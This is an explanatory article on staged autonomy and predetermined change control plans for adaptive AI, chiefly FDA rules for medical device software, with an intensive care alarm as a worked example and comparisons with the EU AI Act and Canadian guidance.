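# Staged autonomy and pre-specified change control for adaptive AI systems in high-stakes settings

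## What are staged autonomy and pre-specified change control?

After a regulator approves an AI system for a high-stakes setting, such as a hospital or a car, the system can change in two ways. The people responsible for it can let it act with less human review, and its maker can update its model. Under staged autonomy, the system gains independence in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the step before. Under pre-specified change control, the maker writes down in advance which model updates it intends to make and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews that plan together with the product.

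The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used a hypothetical alarm system for intensive care as an example in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019). The software reads a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen from the bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects a pattern typical of the onset of instability, so that staff can act before the patient comes to harm.

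Someone has to set two kinds of permission for this software. Permission to act determines what it may do before a human checks its output. It might only sound an alarm for a nurse to interpret, or it might page the emergency team directly or even adjust the patient's oxygen. Permission to change determines whether the maker may retrain the model on data from last year's patients and install the result without a new application.

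A hospital can grant a model more autonomy and permission to change separately. It could let an unchanged model page the emergency team, which would make false alarms much more consequential even though the software's calculations stay the same. Or the maker could retrain the model every month while a nurse still checks every alarm.

In practice, staged autonomy and change control overlap. One modification the FDA expected from makers was to change the software's output from an aid in diagnosis to a definitive diagnosis. That change updates the product and also reduces the clinician's role. The FDA graded software on a four-category international risk scale, according to how serious the patient's condition is and what the output is for. The intensive care alarm falls in category III because it drives decisions in a critical situation. If the same software diagnosed or treated the patient,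 it would fall in category IV, the highest.

Staged autonomy also depends on change control, because an update can undermine the case for the independence a system already has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent may operate. An agent here is software that takes actions, such as running a search or editing a file, rather than only producing text. A new tool, model or working environment can change how the agent deals with its user, so under this scheme any of these can invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it.

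### Why one approval suits a locked system

A regulator who approves an AI product relies on test results for one model on one set of cases. A locked system's model stays fixed until its maker releases a new version, so the same electrocardiogram will produce the same output until then. The patients may change in the meantime, which is a separate problem, but the model in use is still the one the regulator examined. The FDA noted in 2019 that the machine learning software it had authorized so far was typically locked.

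An adaptive system changes after deployment, so a single approval works badly however the regulator applies it. Suppose the alarm turns out to miss instability in patients with pacemakers, and the maker has the data to correct it. If the approval covers only the version submitted, the maker needs a new application, because the FDA requires one when a software change significantly affects performance or safety. Until the FDA decides, the alarm keeps missing instability in these patients. A maker who fears the cost and delay may not apply at all, which would leave the error in place.

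If the maker may update freely, patients with pacemakers get the correction at once. But the original tests were run on a model that is no longer in use. Retraining can shift the outputs for every patient, including those for whom the old version worked well, and nobody has measured by how much. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described this as a basic dilemma for regulators, who can authorize either only the version submitted or a product that keeps learning. They were wary of the second option, warning in remarks reported by Technology Networks in *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* that small, often unnoticed changes to a model's parameters can lead to serious mistakes.

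Pre-specified change control is a compromise in which the regulator approves both a procedure for producing new versions and the limits those versions must stay within. The maker can then release any version within those limits without asking again. The plan is limited by what its author can foresee. It also moves much of the checking from the regulator to the maker, who runs the tests and has an interest in passing them.

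Some people in health care want to go further. In November 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products, held a workshop on autonomous care, and PHTI's summary makes a case against approving fixed model versions at all. Participants argued that models change too quickly for a randomized trial of every version to be feasible. One idea was to validate a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, after which a company could update the underlying model without a full resubmission. Somebody would still have to show that the updated model follows the principle, because a new model can break a rule that the old one followed. PHTI acknowledged that other stakeholders continue to call for evidence from randomized trials.

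### Retraining and continual learning

Adaptive systems differ in how a change reaches the patient. The FDA divided adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm develops new behavior from added data, and updating, in which the new version goes into use. The same heartbeat can therefore produce different outputs before and after an update.

Periodic retraining leaves a gap between learning and updating. The maker collects new cases, trains a candidate model, tests it on held-out data, and releases it if the results are good enough. The model does not change between releases, so people can always tell which version is running and how it performed in testing. Continual learning removes this gap because the software learns from new cases and updates itself while in use, so any check between learning and updating must also be automatic.

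Periodic retraining and continual learning both make a system adaptive in the broad sense. The FDA's 2019 definition of a locked algorithm, however, allowed manual updates, so a model that engineers retrained by hand every quarter counted as locked. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA's later guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that need human input or review.

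The FDA also wants makers to say whether an update will be the same on every device or vary with the hospital or patient, Healthcare Dive reported. A uniform update leaves one model to test, but if the intensive care alarm adapts to each hospital, a hundred hospitals may end up with a hundred different models. Good results in Boston would then be weak evidence that the version in Tucson works.

### Ladders of autonomy

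Permission to act also comes in degrees, and several groups have defined numbered levels for it. The best known set is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels according to who steers, who brakes, who watches the road and who takes over when something fails. Feng, McDonald and Zhang classify AI agents by the role left to the user. PHTI's levels cover software that manages blood pressure drugs. At the lowest level, the software displays readings for a clinician, and at the highest, it starts and adjusts prescriptions alone.

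| Ladder | Steps, from most human involvement to least | Where routine human checking ends |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International: driving | 0 none, 1 driver assistance, 2 partial, 3 conditional, 4 high, 5 full automation | Level 3: the user need not watch the system, but must take over on request |
| Feng and colleagues: AI agents | User as 1 operator, 2 collaborator, 3 consultant, 4 approver, 5 observer | Level 4: the user only clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
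| PHTI: prescribing | 1 assistive, 2 semi-autonomous, 3 supervised autonomy, 4 full autonomy | Level 3: clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold |

The same level number means different things on different autonomy scales. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, while a Level 4 agent still needs its user's approval before a consequential step. At Level 5, or full autonomy, the observer of an agent can only use an emergency off-switch, whereas a passenger in a car can ask it to disengage and may then drive.

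A level records a design choice and does not prove that a system is safe. Under the driving standard, a manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A prototype meant for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally responsible for taking over. SAE International also denies that a higher level is better or more sophisticated. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. A level therefore means little without the conditions under which the system may operate, which the industry calls its operational design domain.

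Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. Their proposed test blurs the distinction somewhat, because it measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends partly on capability. An evaluator first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent reaches a chosen score, and assigns the autonomy level based on the help it needed.

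PHTI found that most existing tools are at the two lowest levels of the prescribing ladder, where randomized trials have shown modest reductions in blood pressure. Level 3 was rare and Level 4 hypothetical. PHTI interprets the trials as building support for the higher levels, but at the lower levels a clinician decides on or approves each medication change, so the trials measured the combined effect of software and clinician.

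A ladder becomes staged autonomy when it has stage gates, which are written conditions that the system must meet before it moves up. For the intensive care alarm, a hospital might begin with a shadow deployment, in which the software runs on live patient data but nobody acts on its output. In the next stage, the software could send alarms to a nurse, and in a later one it could page the emergency team. Each gate would specify a measure, its required value, and the number of patients needed to establish that value.

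### The measures behind the thresholds

Suppose the hospital tests the alarm on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 become unstable. The alarm sounds for 90 of those 100. It also sounds for 90 of the 900 patients who remain stable.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alarm, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 50%.

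Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is, so it can fall even when the model hasn't changed. On an ordinary ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 become unstable, the same alarm, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would sound for 9 of those 10 and for 99 of the 990 stable patients. Its positive predictive value drops to about 8%, and a nurse would answer roughly twelve alarms for each real emergency.

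Many models produce a probability before they give a yes or no, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match the rates at which the predicted events occur. If the alarm software assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, and about 20 of them become unstable, it is well calibrated at that level. If 40 do, the software understates the danger, even if it ranks the sicker patients above the healthier ones.

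All these figures are estimates from samples. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true figure, using a method that would capture it in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the alarm detects 90 of 100 unstable patients, the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. A gate that requires "at least 85%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the observed figure or the lower end of the interval must reach 85%. This alarm would pass only if the gate used the observed figure.

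The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance, relative to a comparator, that still counts as no worse. Suppose the maker retrains the alarm and the margin for sensitivity is five percentage points. The new version detects 89 of another 100 unstable patients, an apparent loss of one point. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 9.5 points to a gain of about 7.5. A loss of more than five points remains plausible, so the new version does not pass. With 1,000 unstable patients in each group and the same detection rates, the interval would run from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.7, and the new version would pass.

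Somebody has to choose the margin by judging how much added risk the update's benefits justify, because statistics alone can't determine it. A margin of five percentage points means accepting up to 50 more missed emergencies per 1,000 unstable patients.

### From the 2019 paper to the present plans

The FDA's discussion paper, published on April 2, 2019, introduced the "predetermined change control plan" for learning software. One part of the plan would state what the maker expected the algorithm to become, and the other would explain how it would get there safely. The maker would only need to document changes within the agreed bounds. There were limits to what a plan could cover. For example, a plan for software that tracks the healing of scars could not allow it to start diagnosing melanoma. The proposal drew on the agency's experience with genetic sequencing tests, for which it had already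 reviewed some modification plans in advance. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) pointed out that the paper imposed no new requirements and that the agency acknowledged it might need new legal authority to carry out the proposal in full.

The FDA followed with an action plan in January 2021 (Lenz, 2021, *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices*). Congress authorized predetermined change control plans by statute in December 2022, and the FDA issued draft guidance on them in April 2023. That October, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published five shared principles (MHRA, 2023, *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*). The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. Under the current version, *Marketing Submission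 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker describes the planned modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once the plan is authorized, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new marketing submission for each one.

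## How does a predetermined change control plan work?

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, is the legal basis for these plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, it is an exception within US device law, under which the FDA otherwise judges a product at a single point in time.

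To qualify for the exception, a device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the maker of a weak alarm cannot win authorization by promising to retrain it later. In the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that this route accounts for over 90% of clearances of AI devices. A device on this route must stay substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. If other makers use the device as a predicate, they must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, so that new products are not compared with a version the agency has never examined.

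The FDA's guidance on writing a plan only makes recommendations, so a maker may propose a different approach, but an authorized plan is binding. Departing from it would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The December 2024 guidance divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 version keeps all three, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. That version also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

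### The description of modifications

In the first part of the plan, the maker lists each change it intends to make, the reason for it and how often to expect it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need an application. The maker handles smaller changes through its quality system, the documented procedures it follows to design and manufacture the device.

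The FDA considers three kinds of change suitable:

- retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same type of signal, to improve measured performance
- accepting new sources of input, such as another model of scanner
- improving or extending performance for a particular group of patients within the population the device already serves

The planned changes must not alter the device's intended use. The agency also generally expects them to preserve the indications for use, which are the conditions and patients for which the maker labels the device.

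The FDA's guidance uses the intensive care alarm as a worked example. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data so that it sounds fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many patients at the onset of instability. To pass, the new version must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity must not fall below the original's by more than a non-inferiority margin. The example uses letters in place of values, but the FDA expects a real plan to give specific criteria whenever possible. Suppose the original alarm detects 90% of unstable patients and sounds for 10% of stable ones, and the margin is five percentage points.

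The maker's goal is to keep or raise sensitivity, but a version that misses a few more emergencies can still meet the threshold if it also sounds fewer false alarms.

### The modification protocol

The second part explains how the maker will build, test and release each change. Its four components are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For a plan with several changes, the FDA suggests a table that matches each change to its methods.

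Data management starts with separating the data into three sets. Developers use training data to build the model and tuning data to choose among candidate versions. They use test data only to measure the resulting model's performance, and the maker must keep that set away from the people and procedures involved in development. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data, since a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital and then fail in another.

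Even a well-guarded test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a maker tries twenty candidate versions on the same patients and keeps the best, part of the apparent improvement is luck. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

The maker must also specify in advance the reference standard, the method for deciding each patient's true condition. For the alarm, this might be the judgment of three intensive care doctors who review each record without seeing the alarm's output. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs a new application.

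For retraining, the maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers the retraining. The trigger could be a date, a set amount of new data or a drift in the data. For example, the alarm's maker might retrain the model once a year, adjusting its internal weights but not how the software processes the electrocardiogram. If the maker also plans to change the model's structure, it has to justify that separately.

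The performance evaluation part of the plan sets out the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which matters when small losses accumulate over several updates. The maker also has to explain how it will check high-risk subgroups and ensure that a gain in one measure does not hide an unacceptable loss in another.

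Suppose the alarm's maker has set aside records from 1,000 unstable and 9,000 stable patients and runs both versions on all of them. The original detects 900 of the unstable patients. The retrained version detects 890, because it catches 20 that the original missed but misses 30 that the original caught. Sensitivity falls by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. The whole interval lies within the five-point margin, so sensitivity passes. The interval is narrower than it would be if each version were tested on a separate group of 1,000 unstable patients, because only the 50 patients on whom the versions disagree create uncertainty about the difference.

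Among the stable patients, the new version avoids 270 of the original's 900 false alarms but adds 90 new ones, which leaves 720. The false alarm rate falls from 10% to 8%, and the interval for the reduction runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points. The new version passes this test too, so the maker can release it.

If either test fails, the maker must record the failure and keep that version out of use. It can't relax the margin after seeing the result, because a change to an authorized plan generally needs a new application. The one exception is that the maker may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure is unrelated to the specifics of the plan. A corrupted data file would be a good reason to retest. But the maker does the investigating, and each extra attempt gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck.

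Update procedures cover the release and what follows. For the alarm, the maker revises the labeling to show the new performance, informs the hospitals and documents the change in its quality system. In an appendix, the FDA suggests that makers and reviewers also consider whether users can decline the update, how someone will verify that critical functions such as alarms still work after installation, how the maker will track adverse events for each version, and under what conditions it will restore an earlier one. The FDA does not expect every plan to answer all of these questions, so a maker could have a precise threshold for releasing a version and only a vague one for withdrawing it.

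### The impact assessment

In the third part, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the plan. For each change, the maker compares the unchanged device with a version that has only that change, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if all of them are made.

For the alarm, the benefit is fewer interruptions for nurses, and the main risk is that the extra missed emergencies fall mostly on one group, such as patients with pacemakers. If the plan also lets the maker connect the software to a new brand of bedside monitor, the assessment has to cover the retrained model running on the new monitor's signals, because testing each change separately might miss a problem with the combination.

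The maker writes this assessment before any of the new versions exist, so it is partly a forecast. The FDA can ask for revisions to the plan during its review. If problems remain, the agency may authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Each significant change then needs its own application.

### Changes that fall outside the plan

The alarm also shows how close a prohibited change can be to a permitted one. In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can now predict instability before onset. The maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions of a future state. The FDA drew similar boundaries for the other five hypothetical devices in the guidance.

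| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Use on two more smartphones that meet the camera specifications | Use with a thermographic camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
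| Shoulder ultrasound | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Imaging of possible cancers | Faster detection without a loss of accuracy | Use in a new patient population or with a different drug dose |

The skin lesion software is the example closest to staged autonomy. It was meant for primary care providers, and the maker now wants a version that tells patients whether to see a dermatologist. The software would analyze the lesion in the same way, but patients would get the output directly rather than through a clinician. The FDA requires a new application because the plan did not consider the risks of that arrangement. A maker can thus have a plan that permits considerable changes to its model and still have to return to the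 agency before the software may act with less supervision.

### Automatic updates and updates for one site

The maker must state whether people or software will implement each change. Someone at the company can stop a manual update that looks wrong, but the acceptance criteria for an automatic update have to cover every problem a sensible engineer would have noticed.

The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, but sees them as more complex. It suggests that makers set clear limits on how far the software may change itself and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. For example, the alarm's maker might let the software adjust the risk score that triggers the alarm, within a fixed range, while the rest of the model stays the same.

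If a change applies only to certain hospitals or patients, the plan must identify the local conditions that justify it, and the labeling should describe the version in use at each site. The FDA's ventilator example includes such a change, with retraining and release only at the sites concerned.

An experiment in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why a maker might want local versions. The researchers trained models to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, and tested each model on images from the other two. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

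A model trained at the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Wu and colleagues retrained it on 5,000 Boston cases, which raised its score there to 0.883 but lowered its score at its original site from 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised performance at the new site by an average of 0.075 and lowered it at the old site by 0.176. The researchers retrained only on data from the new site, and mixing in older cases would probably have reduced the loss. Still, a maker who sent the Boston version to every hospital would have harmed patients elsewhere.

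However, local versions need local evidence, which is hard to collect. A hospital with 100 unstable patients a year would need ten years to match the 1,000 in the alarm's test set. By then, its patients and equipment might have changed enough to make the earliest records useless. A maker could accept a wider margin or pool data from similar hospitals, but either choice would make it less certain that the update works at that site.

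### How makers have used the plans

Before plans became available, makers rarely reported retraining their models. Wu and colleagues grouped 567 FDA authorizations, the latest from July 2023, into 416 devices. They counted an authorization as an update if the maker had used its own earlier AI device of the same type as the predicate. By this count, makers had updated 101 devices but reported retraining only six of them on new data. The median time between an authorization and the next update was 17 months.

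The number of retrained models may have been higher. Makers described model changes in another 22 devices only vaguely, with phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", and this method could not detect changes too small to need an application. The most common update, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task. One maker extended a program that detected wrist fractures to cover ankles, elbows and other parts of the body. Wu and colleagues concluded that makers had a much stronger economic incentive to market new features than to improve the original model.

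*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest count. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's (2026) report on the study, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorized the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023. Uptake may have grown since then. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports 10.2% for new clearances in 2025, but it took this figure from a consultancy, and the figure needs independent confirmation.

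Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attributed it to unidentified barriers. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which is evidence against the idea that only large or practiced companies can manage the process. The older data suggest another explanation. Makers most often returned to the FDA to add a new task, which a plan usually cannot cover. In the feeding tube example, the maker needs a new application to detect collapsed lungs even if the new function is as accurate as the old one. If makers still have the same commercial priorities, a plan would cover few of the changes they want to make.

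Individual devices show what plans permit better than counts of plans do. Fibresolve is software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and its maker has already released an update under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the plan required the updated software to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and performance in subgroups had to be non-inferior to the previous version's. Much as in the alarm example, engineers retrain a model for the same purpose, test it against fixed criteria and then release it.

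### What the public can see

One criticism of the plans is that patients, doctors and researchers see too little of them. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. It also recommends that the labeling disclose the plan and, as updates arrive, describe the new version's performance and the data behind it. Makers may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

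Public disclosure of these plans is uneven. Eglovitch reported that public documents mentioned a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The documents mentioned all four for 72% of the plans, which leaves about a dozen devices with at least one element missing from the public record. Even a summary that mentions a protocol may omit the sample size or the margin, both of which readers need to judge whether the test is demanding. Li and colleagues reviewed public summaries for AI devices generally and found that some covered validation in a few sentences while others discussed the results over several pages.

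Users may also miss an update. Among the plans that specified how the maker would notify them, 70% used changes to labeling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software and 30% direct correspondence. A nurse who answers the alarm every night is unlikely to reread its instructions, and so may never learn of an update announced only through a revised label.

The plans could also make completed updates harder to trace. Wu and colleagues could count updates because each one in their data had produced a new public authorization. A maker that follows a plan records the change in its own quality system and files no new application. The FDA expects a summary of such changes if the maker later applies for something else, but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Until then, outsiders depend on the labeling. The FDA's recommendations would address much of this criticism if makers followed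 them fully. The agency could go further, because section 515C lets it set requirements for labeling, for performance, and for notification when a device does not work as intended under its plan.

### Planned updates and learning in use

Another criticism is that the plans suit small, predictable updates better than systems that learn while in use. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of EU proposals that include similar plans, argues that a maker can include only the changes it anticipates when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate what will change. For example, a hospital might adopt a new treatment that changes what instability looks like on the monitor. If the alarm then needs a new laboratory value as input, but its plan covers only retraining on the existing signals, the maker has to apply again.

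The FDA replies that its guidance covers continuous learning and that it will consider automatic updates. But the law limits plans to "planned changes", and the agency advises makers to keep those changes few and specific. In all six of its examples, the manufacturer makes the changes, and none describes software that installs its own updates. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, describes AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorization.

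The criticism is therefore largely correct as a description, although the restriction is partly deliberate. The FDA can judge a plan only if it knows what the maker intends to change and how the maker will detect a bad result, and open-ended learning makes both harder to specify. Planned retraining also matters more than the word "small" suggests. Only six of the 416 devices in the 2024 analysis had reported any retraining on new data, so a plan that leads a maker to retrain and properly test its model every year would be a considerable change from past practice.

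## Where do other regulators draw the line between an update and a new system?

In the US, a medical device maker can release a retrained model without a new application if its authorized plan covers the change. The European Union's AI Act, which applies across industries, contains a similar but much shorter exemption. Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service. Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations inspect the manufacturer's process for issuing updates.

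### The European test for a substantial modification

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must first show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

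The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so the test can apply to a change in autonomy as well as a change in the model. Suppose the maker of the intensive care alarm sold it as an aid for nurses and now wants it to adjust a patient's oxygen on its own. Its intended purpose has changed, and the old arrangements for human oversight are no longer suitable.

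Retraining for the same purpose is harder to classify, because it depends on what it means to "affect" compliance. The retrained alarm's sensitivity fell from 90% to 89%, while its false alarm rate fell from 10% to 8%. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to declare a system's accuracy, so the maker has to correct them. On a narrow reading, that correction is enough, because the new version then meets every requirement. On a broad reading, the update affects compliance because the evidence of compliance came from a different model.

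The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* supports the broad reading, under which a system counts as new after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. But recitals can only help interpret a law's articles, not override them. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Without them, two careful makers who retrain similar models could disagree about whether they need a new assessment.

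A hospital that retrains the alarm on its own patients' data may also take on the maker's legal role, because under the Act whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the original maker must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The maker can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that exception would hardly help a company whose product was high-risk from the start.

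### Changes planned at the first assessment

The Act's closest equivalent to the US plan is in the European Commission's text of *Article 43*. When a high-risk system continues to learn after release, a change to the system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Nobody can predict exactly how a model will change as it learns, so the provider would presumably have to document limits, such as a minimum sensitivity. A version outside those limits would lose the exemption.

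It is less clear whether this exemption covers a model that engineers retrain once a year. Recital 128 describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which sounds like continual learning rather than scheduled retraining. But the provider may not need the exemption. For any system, the definition of substantial modification only covers changes that the provider neither foresaw nor planned, so retraining planned at the first assessment should not require a new one.

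The Act gives less detail than the FDA about what such a plan must contain. The maker must describe the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, but the Act does not specify separate test sets or acceptance criteria for each update. It also does not expressly stop a maker from planning a change of intended purpose, which a US plan cannot include. A maker who did so would still need evidence at the first assessment that the system was fit for the later purpose, so the extra freedom may help little in practice.

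The amount of outside review also varies. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself. The same company can then write the list of permitted changes, approve it and apply it. For most medical AI, a notified body, which is an outside organization that a national authority has designated to assess products, does the assessment and reads the list.

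### Feedback loops and monitoring

Developers of a system that continues to learn while in use have two further duties under Article 15. They must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and they must have measures to deal with any such feedback loop. The alarm could create a loop if nurses treated patients early because of a warning and the software then recorded those warnings as false. Annual retraining could include the same misleading records, but the provision mentions only systems that continue to learn.

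*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of every high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing performance data throughout the system's life, in enough detail to judge whether it still complies. Hospitals may supply some of that data. *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn.

The Act sets no limit on how far performance may fall before the provider must respond. The Commission could originally impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced that power with a duty to publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. This gives providers flexibility but will make their plans harder to compare.

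### When the European rules begin

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses the Act lists directly, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the EU product laws it lists, including medical devices.

The articles on reassessment and monitoring are not in the postponed sections, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But they have little practical effect while the rules that determine whether a system is high-risk, and the requirements it must then meet, are postponed.

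Older systems are subject to yet another test. If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model of device before the relevant date, it can go on selling units of the same model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends this exemption and brings in all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment. (Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.)

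This could discourage useful retraining of the alarm. A maker who sells it in July 2028 stays outside the high-risk rules if the alarm is never updated, but may have to comply in full if retraining it in 2029 to correct its errors on patients with pacemakers counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus does not settle whether new model weights alone would count. The maker also can't argue that the change was planned at the alarm's first assessment under the Act, because there was no such assessment.

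### How the AI Act fits with medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to get its notified body's approval before changing an approved device in a way that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The current regulation has no counterpart to a predetermined change control plan, so a planned update could be exempt from reassessment under the AI Act but still need approval as a change to the device. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* concludes that it is unclear how the two laws apply together to devices that continue to learn.

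The Omnibus reduces some of the duplication. A device maker follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. Notified bodies that already assess devices may also assess compliance with those requirements if regulators have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must also specify where device law or another product law gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duty under the AI Act can be limited. It may limit the duty on feedback loops this way, but not the articles on reassessment or monitoring.

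In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would introduce change control plans and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most of its provisions no longer apply directly. The Omnibus has already moved machinery there. Legislators told the Commission to write the AI Act's technical requirements and monitoring duty into machinery law, but they left out the article on reassessment, which contains the exemption for planned changes. If they treat devices the same way, devices will keep that exemption only if the device regulations contain their own version, which makes the proposed change control plans considerably more important.

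### The joint principles, Canada and Britain

In October 2023, the American, Canadian and British regulators published five principles to prevent such differences among themselves. Under these principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the device. "Focused and bounded" means that the maker lists specific changes within the original intended use and has a way to detect and reverse a change that fails its criteria. The principle on risk covers the cumulative effect of changes as well as each change alone. Transparency includes telling users how the maker will respond if the device performs differently than expected.

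The principles are not binding and contain no sample sizes or margins. A maker could follow all five and still need a separate application in each country. But the principles give the three regulators a shared idea of a plan's purpose, and Canada has since put that idea into practice.

Health Canada's guidance on machine learning devices, published in February 2025, lets a maker include a plan in its application for a device license. The plan has the same three parts as the American version. The maker of a higher-risk device normally needs a license amendment before it makes a significant change, but it doesn't need one for changes in a plan that Health Canada has authorized.

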